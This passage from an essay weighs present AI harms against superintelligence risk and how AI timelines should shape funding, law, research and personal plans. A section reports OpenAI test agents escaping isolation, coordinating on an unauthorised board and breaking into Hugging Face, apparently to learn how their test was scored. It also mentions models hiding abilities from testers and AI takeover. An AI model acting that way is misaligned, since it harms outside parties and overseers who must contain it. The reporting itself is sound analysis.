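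One commenter on the essay replied with an example from biology. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, but inventing better precautions is still worthwhile. The world needs people to design them and other people to make laboratories use them. Another commenter thought there would be a critical period of at most a few decades, after which systems much smarter than people would make most of today's institutional problems obsolete. Casper doubted this and warned that people could easily use the idea to justify harmful actions.

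Casper's objection is a good argument against planning around a single year. Forecasters changed direction twice in about eighteen months, and a government can't reorganise its regulators each time. But timelines still matter for choosing between the measures he favours. If AGI may arrive in two years, a government might lend experts to its regulator now instead of founding a new agency that would take five years to staff.

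### Are these separate problems?

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call it a mistake to treat problems such as privacy and bias as unconnected with the risks of superhuman AI. For example, a bank may be unable to explain why its AI refuses loans. Not knowing how a system reaches its decisions would be far more dangerous if the system ran a power grid or did AI research. A regulator with the right and the skill to inspect the bank's model would also be better prepared to inspect a more powerful one.

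Present harms might also add up to a catastrophe without superintelligence. In "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse. For example, deepfakes might destroy trust in the news, job losses might cause unrest, and cyberattacks might damage hospitals. A pandemic would then do much more harm than it would have before.

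*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar argument and describes how existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity. It is, by its own description, only a first step, and it doesn't estimate how likely these chains of events are. Each event is plausible, but a long chain of them can still be improbable.

Short timelines leave fewer years for harms to accumulate before superintelligence arrives. But they also leave no time to build new institutions, so governments would have to face AGI with the regulators and laws they are creating now to deal with present harms. A country that can't hold a company accountable for a discriminatory hiring tool in 2027 probably won't be able to make it stop a dangerous training run in 2028.

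People can cooperate without first settling their deeper disagreement. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could both support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents.

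Addressing near-term concerns and superintelligence together reduces the conflict over laws and institutions much more than the conflict over donations. An audit for racial bias won't reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers, and research on controlling superintelligence won't remove a deepfake from a website. Preventing malaria has almost nothing to do with either kind of work.

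### What happens to public concern

Researchers can partly test whether talk of superintelligence displaces concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did so in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

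Three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years or how serious they would be. The June experiment included all three questions.

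The existential headlines had an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen in the same group. This table shows how they changed compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | June 2024 |
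|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, out of 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years, out of 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happened, out of 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction claim, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The reported significance level implies that the June data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, and so with a very small distraction effect at most.

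Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that warnings about extinction increase concern about extinction without reducing concern about AI's immediate harms. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

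This is good evidence about how people react to a few headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, and none of the groups tested whether it matters how soon a catastrophe is expected. Participants could also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas newspapers and governments have to divide limited space and money between them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that the public responds more to messages about present harms, such as those to jobs, relationships or mental health, than to warnings of extinction. They argue that these warnings haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, people who fear superintelligence would gain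 more support by talking about present harms than by competing with them for attention.

Experts don't seem to have abandoned present harms either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 types of AI risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, the centralisation of power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%. Random choices would have given each type 12.5%, so even the most common worry was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. No single risk dominated, though one survey can't show whether experts' priorities had changed.

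### Money, careers and legislators' time

The critics' complaint was always about institutions as much as opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which does not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

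*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype, the hype brings investment, and the investment draws attention away from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the worry about extinction. More investment also needn't reduce attention to present harms, since companies worry about any harm that damages their brand. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

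Whether research funding for AI risk comes at the expense of near-term concerns depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded both malaria prevention and work on catastrophic AI risk, mostly from one couple's fortune, so those two causes do compete. But if such a foundation moves money from malaria to AI risk, the loss falls on people at risk of malaria, not on victims of biased hiring systems. If an AI company's founder who would otherwise have given nothing starts giving to AI safety, no other cause loses funding.

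Careers work in a similar way. Casper told Shapira that he was choosing between AI and biotechnology when he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018, and that he dropped his other plans soon afterwards, so biotechnology presumably lost a researcher. But he now spends about half his time on governance, and some of his technical work aims to make AI models harder to misuse, which could also help against sexual deepfakes.

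Examples like these show that displacement can happen but not how common it is. A better test would be to follow foundations and university departments for several years and compare those that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that didn't. Total spending on each problem is weak evidence, because ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI.

Legislators' time is harder to expand than money, since a committee can hold only so many hearings. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords report warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyberattacks, terrorist content and material showing the sexual exploitation of children.

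Recent laws suggest that fear of superintelligence still leaves room for other legislation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts some kinds of surveillance, regulates AI used in hiring, and requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic risks. In the United States, Congress passed the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes in 2025, before it had passed any law on the risk of losing control of AI. However, nobody knows what legislators would have done without the fear of superintelligence.

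When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it moved attention from one present harm to others, as well as towards extreme risks. It announced that the institute would not focus on bias, but it also created a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI systems caused harm that many people also took as a warning about the future. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it later paused some of its training.

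METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

For Hugging Face, this was a security breach, and it happened without superintelligence. By the DAIR statement's reasoning, OpenAI is responsible because it built the agents, told them to practise hacking and failed to contain them. Descriptions of "rogue AI" can obscure that responsibility. On this reading, OpenAI should face the same questions as any other company whose product damages someone else's property.

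People who worry about superintelligence noticed that the agents had cooperated in large numbers, without permission, to pursue a goal their makers hadn't intended. More capable agents that did the same might be impossible to stop. The attack is only limited evidence for that fear, because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task and, by METR's account, they were preoccupied with a test score, which is far from trying to take power. But the fear doesn't depend on agents wanting power, only on their pursuing some goal in harmful ways and people being unable to contain them. Both happened on a small scale in July.

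Both readings lead to many of the same demands. Stronger isolation, outside monitoring of dangerous tests and a legal duty to report breaches would protect companies like Hugging Face now and give people more warning if a more capable system escaped. Legislators could also pursue both concerns. When Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, as Axios reported, he could ask about the damage already done and about what the next model might do.

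People with different timelines may still disagree about what OpenAI should do. If AGI is twenty years away, OpenAI can improve how it isolates its agents after each failure, as engineers have done with the safety of aircraft and power stations. But if superintelligence might arrive in 2027 or 2028, OpenAI may have few chances to learn from failures before then. Someone who believes this will want OpenAI to stop training more capable agents until it can show that it's able to contain them.

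## How to divide effort when the date is uncertain

Short timelines are mostly a reason to choose projects that produce results soon, and much less a reason to choose a particular subject. A law that makes websites remove sexual deepfakes within two days could help people next year. A programme that recruits school pupils into AI safety research might produce its first experienced researchers in 2036. If AGI arrives in 2028, the deepfake law will probably have done more good, even though it addresses a present harm and the recruitment programme is meant to help with superintelligence.

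### What a short timeline costs a slow project

Suppose a programme produces one unit of benefit a year for 20 years, and there's a 35% chance that AI makes everything it does after the second year irrelevant. It produces its first two units whatever happens and has a 65% chance of producing the other 18:

2 + 0.65 × 18 = 13.7

Its expected benefit falls by about a third, from 20 units to 13.7. A programme that delivers all its benefit within two years loses none of it.

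The slow programme may still be the better choice. If the quick one produces 10 units in total, the slow one is better as long as the chance that AI makes the slow programme's later work irrelevant is below 56%. If the quick one produces 15 units, that threshold falls to 28%.

In this example, AI arrives after the second year or not at all. If it instead has a 12% chance of arriving each year, the slow programme's expected benefit is only about 6.8 units, and even a programme that produces one unit a year for two years loses about a sixth of its value.

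It's also doubtful that later benefits would vanish. A regulator that has spent two years hiring skilled inspectors may be far more useful after AGI arrives than before. The table shows the slow programme's expected benefit when AI destroys its later benefits, halves them or doubles them:

| Chance that AI arrives after year two | Later benefits vanish | Later benefits halve | Later benefits double |
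|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2 | 19.1 | 21.8 |
| 35% | 13.7 | 16.9 | 26.3 |
| 60% | 9.2 | 14.6 | 30.8 |

So a high chance of early AGI is a reason to favour some slow projects, if AGI would make their results more valuable.

Some benefits that look quick also take decades to arrive in full. A bed net can save a child from malaria this year, but most of the benefit is the 60 or so years of life that follow. If a superintelligence kills everyone in 2029, the child gains only two or three of those years, but if superintelligence goes well, the child may have a much better life than anyone now assumes.

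### The case for planning around early dates

A commenter on Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) sees about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and thinks most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter argues that few people are prepared for an early date, and that the danger would probably be greater then, so there is more risk to reduce. It's also easier, in the commenter's view, to plan for a world that still resembles today's.

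How much one more person adds to the work on a problem can depend heavily on how many others work on it. If ten people work on it before 2028, one more adds 10% to the effort, but if a thousand people will have worked on it by 2040, one more adds only 0.1%.

Planning for an early date is also easier to correct. Someone who prepares for 2028 can start preparing for 2040 if AGI hasn't arrived, but someone who prepares for 2040 can't go back if it arrives in 2028. The commenter adds that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AGI comes early. Some slower work still has to start now, because a research field that takes 15 years to build won't otherwise be ready in 2041.

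Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) that nobody had published a detailed enough plan for AGI by 2027. He imagined an AI company telling him that it expected to build AGI by then and would follow his advice if this delayed it by no more than three months. He could list suggestions, but thought they were far from sufficient.

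Hobbhahn assumed that safety researchers would make no major breakthroughs in the two or three years available, and that Britain and the United States would pass no major AI laws. He then set two minimum goals for an AI company: make its most capable model extremely hard to steal, and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up research isn't secretly working against its users. These goals are much narrower than those in most writing about AI risk, and a company could start on both with existing techniques.

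More detailed plans have appeared since. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a year-by-year scenario to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on how to carry it out. But the scenario describes things going about as well as they can, whereas Hobbhahn asked what to do about a company that refuses to wait. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that he still hadn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

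### The case for leaving room for later dates

If AGI arrives before any new techniques or laws do, most people can do very little about it. A few companies would make the important decisions, and a teacher or a local politician can't make an AI model harder to steal. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks AGI is probably decades away, argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that people who can't help if AGI comes in five years should work on something that would help if it comes in 20 or 50.

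Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also described how funders could neglect slow projects even if their forecasts were correct. Suppose a hundred funders all give AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, and all rank the quick projects highest. If they fund only the top few, slow projects get nothing, despite a 30% chance that the world will have time for them. People then stop proposing slow projects, and the funders see no good ones to support. He wrote that this "oversaturates fast interventions and leaves slow interventions undone". Funders can avoid the problem by checking what others already fund. In 2025, he still thought that people working on AI risk put too much emphasis on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

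Ord, whose median date for transformative AI is 2038, estimated how much the risk of early AI reduces the expected value of writing a book. He expects a book to take about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write and publish it. He gives AI about a one-in-five chance of transforming the world before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he allowed for a loss of up to half, and said that a slow project could easily make up for this if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one.

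A slow project with a chance p of arriving too late has to be 1/(1 − p) times as good as a quick one to be worth choosing. That is 1.25 times as good at Ord's 20%, twice as good at 50%, and ten times as good at 90%. Ord's argument is therefore much weaker for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. But it doesn't fail completely, because a person's best option can easily be several times better than their second best.

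Ord nearly didn't write his earlier book, *The Precipice*, because he worried that AGI was too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. Giving What We Can, an organisation for people who pledge to donate part of their income, has grown to more than 10,000 members since he helped found it in 2009. Both show what slow projects can achieve, but they come from years in which AGI didn't arrive, so they aren't evidence that there will be time for another.

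### Does effort achieve more if AGI comes early?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. "Leverage" here means how much good an effort does if automation comes on a given date, regardless of how likely that date is.

For work to prevent an AI takeover, Forethought calculates leverage by multiplying two numbers. One is how much the work reduces the chance of a takeover, and the other is how valuable the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize power, or if a war wrecks civilisation anyway. Two researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance of avoiding several such failures and reaching a very good future:

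| AI research automated by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The estimates for 2035 are higher than those for 2027 mainly because slower progress would make it harder for a small group to seize power. The estimates for 2045 are lower because the researchers think China would be more likely to lead in AI by then, and that power would be more likely to end up in very few hands if it did.

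By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. If 2035 were also twice as likely, the reduction in the 2027 case would have to be 2.6 to 3.1 points.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve 1.5 times as much if AGI comes early, so they should plan for that. Donors probably can't, because there isn't time to train enough people or build enough organisations to use tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. Forethought suggests they plan for dates nearer 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively plan for 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided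 an AI takeover if AGI comes then.

The estimates are very weak evidence. Mia's figure for 2027 is almost five times Will's, mostly because she gives a 57% chance that people with good enough values will have power, while he gives 16%. Both say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest with a slightly different model or on another day. The advice to donors is more convincing, because it depends mainly on how long it takes to spend money well.

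### Laws and safety research

Hobbhahn assumes there won't be time for major legislation, but there may still be time for narrower laws. The Take It Down Act made publishing sexual deepfakes a crime immediately and gave websites a year to set up a way for victims to get images removed. A law like this can have most of its effect before 2028. A licensing system for every company that uses AI in hiring would take much longer, so someone who expects AGI soon might start with a rule that companies must disclose when AI has rejected an applicant.

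Another commenter on *Broad timelines* complains that research on problems other than controlling AI almost never addresses how to solve them if timelines are short. The best answer the commenter has found is to pause AI development. A successful pause would make slow projects more valuable in general. In the 20-year example, reducing the chance of early AI from 35% to 15% raises the expected benefit by 3.6 units, to 17.3.

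For safety research, the main problem is the long training period. A student who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2032, perhaps too late to help. But students can do useful work before they graduate, and a project that produces results in its first year is a better choice than one that needs all five. Forethought thinks an early date for AGI favours making detailed plans for using existing safety techniques, and counts against recruiting school pupils or helping junior politicians start their careers. Researchers who work together on urgent problems now could move on to problems that take longer if AGI turns out to be further away.

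### Global health and animal welfare

Charity evaluators usually value a benefit less the later it comes. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, gave too little weight to the chance of transformative AI when it set its discount rate at 4% a year. At that rate, one unit of benefit a year for 20 years is worth 13.6 units today, almost the same as in the example with a 35% chance of early AI. Raising the rate to 9% to allow for AI would reduce that value to 9.1 units.

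Although a higher discount rate doesn't give GiveWell's donors a reason to abandon global health, it favours the programmes whose benefits come sooner. Treating children for parasitic worms, for instance, would look worse compared with bed nets, because much of its estimated benefit is higher earnings decades later. Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* reaches a similar conclusion and cautiously recommends that funders of present-day causes also spend somewhat faster.

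In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, offers a simpler reason to donate soon: if superintelligence goes horribly, there will be no chance to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help much. This leaves out the possibility that AI makes some countries extremely rich while others remain poor, in which case a donor who had waited might be able to do far more. The argument is a reasonable one for giving somewhat earlier, but a weak one for giving everything away now.

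Timelines affect animal welfare work in much the same way. If a supermarket promises to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2032, AGI may arrive before any hens benefit, so a campaign for a smaller change next year could be worth more. For scientists trying to grow meat from cells, however, the problem is that AI might soon do the research far more cheaply. In the discussion of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025), Constance Li, who works on AI and animals, said she was looking for people to prepare for what animal welfare work would need after AGI.

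*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* makes the same point about charitable funders generally. It compares AGI with Donald Trump's 2024 election victory, which global health and climate funders hadn't prepared for properly even though it had about a 50% chance. A funder can reasonably spend a little on working out what it would do if AGI came, even if it doesn't think AGI is likely by 2028.

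### Education and savings

Suppose a four-year degree costs $30,000 a year, including lost wages, and then raises a graduate's earnings by $20,000 a year for 40 years. The student pays $120,000 to gain $800,000. The degree is worth it on average unless the chance that AI wipes out the whole gain by graduation is above 85%. For a student who values money 5% less for each year of delay, that threshold falls to about 60%.

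On these figures, few forecasts justify leaving university, especially since AI could also take the job the student would leave for. A short timeline is a better reason to avoid an expensive degree with a small payoff, or to choose a course that still has some value if the student stops halfway.

Saving for retirement is similar. Someone who stops saving $6,000 a year for two years has $12,000 more to spend now. Invested at 5% above inflation, that money would be worth about $77,000 after another 38 years. Even with a 35% chance that it becomes useless, it is worth $50,000 on average. Savings might matter more than usual if people lose their jobs to AI but still have to pay rent, though only if they can withdraw the money. Someone worried about losing a job in 2028 should therefore keep more in an ordinary account and less in a pension they can't touch until they are 60.

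### Plans that work for either date

Mowshowitz proposes a test for any plan about AI. A plan fails if it would take too long if superintelligence arrived in 2027. It also fails if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

Some efforts are worthwhile whether AGI arrives within two years or much later. Making AI models harder to steal is an easy case because it protects companies from criminals now, and they will need it whenever AGI arrives. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents also qualifies, because the reports would be useful within months and the record would become more valuable over the years. Bed nets are worth funding on either timeline because malaria kills children every year. For an individual, keeping a few months' wages in the bank is also worthwhile either way.

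Someone who gives up a degree and spends all their savings will be badly off if AGI doesn't come until 2045. A government that spends its whole AI safety budget on training PhD students would be unprepared if AGI came in 2028. It could prepare for both an early and a late arrival by also hiring people who can test today's models, even if this means training fewer students.

Ord thinks no individual has to prepare for every date, as long as someone is preparing for each plausible one. A researcher who can improve a company's security this year should probably do that, while someone with a rare chance to build an important institution over the next decade shouldn't give it up just because AI might come first. A plan that consisted only of building that institution would fail Mowshowitz's test, but a foundation's plan to fund both kinds of work would pass.
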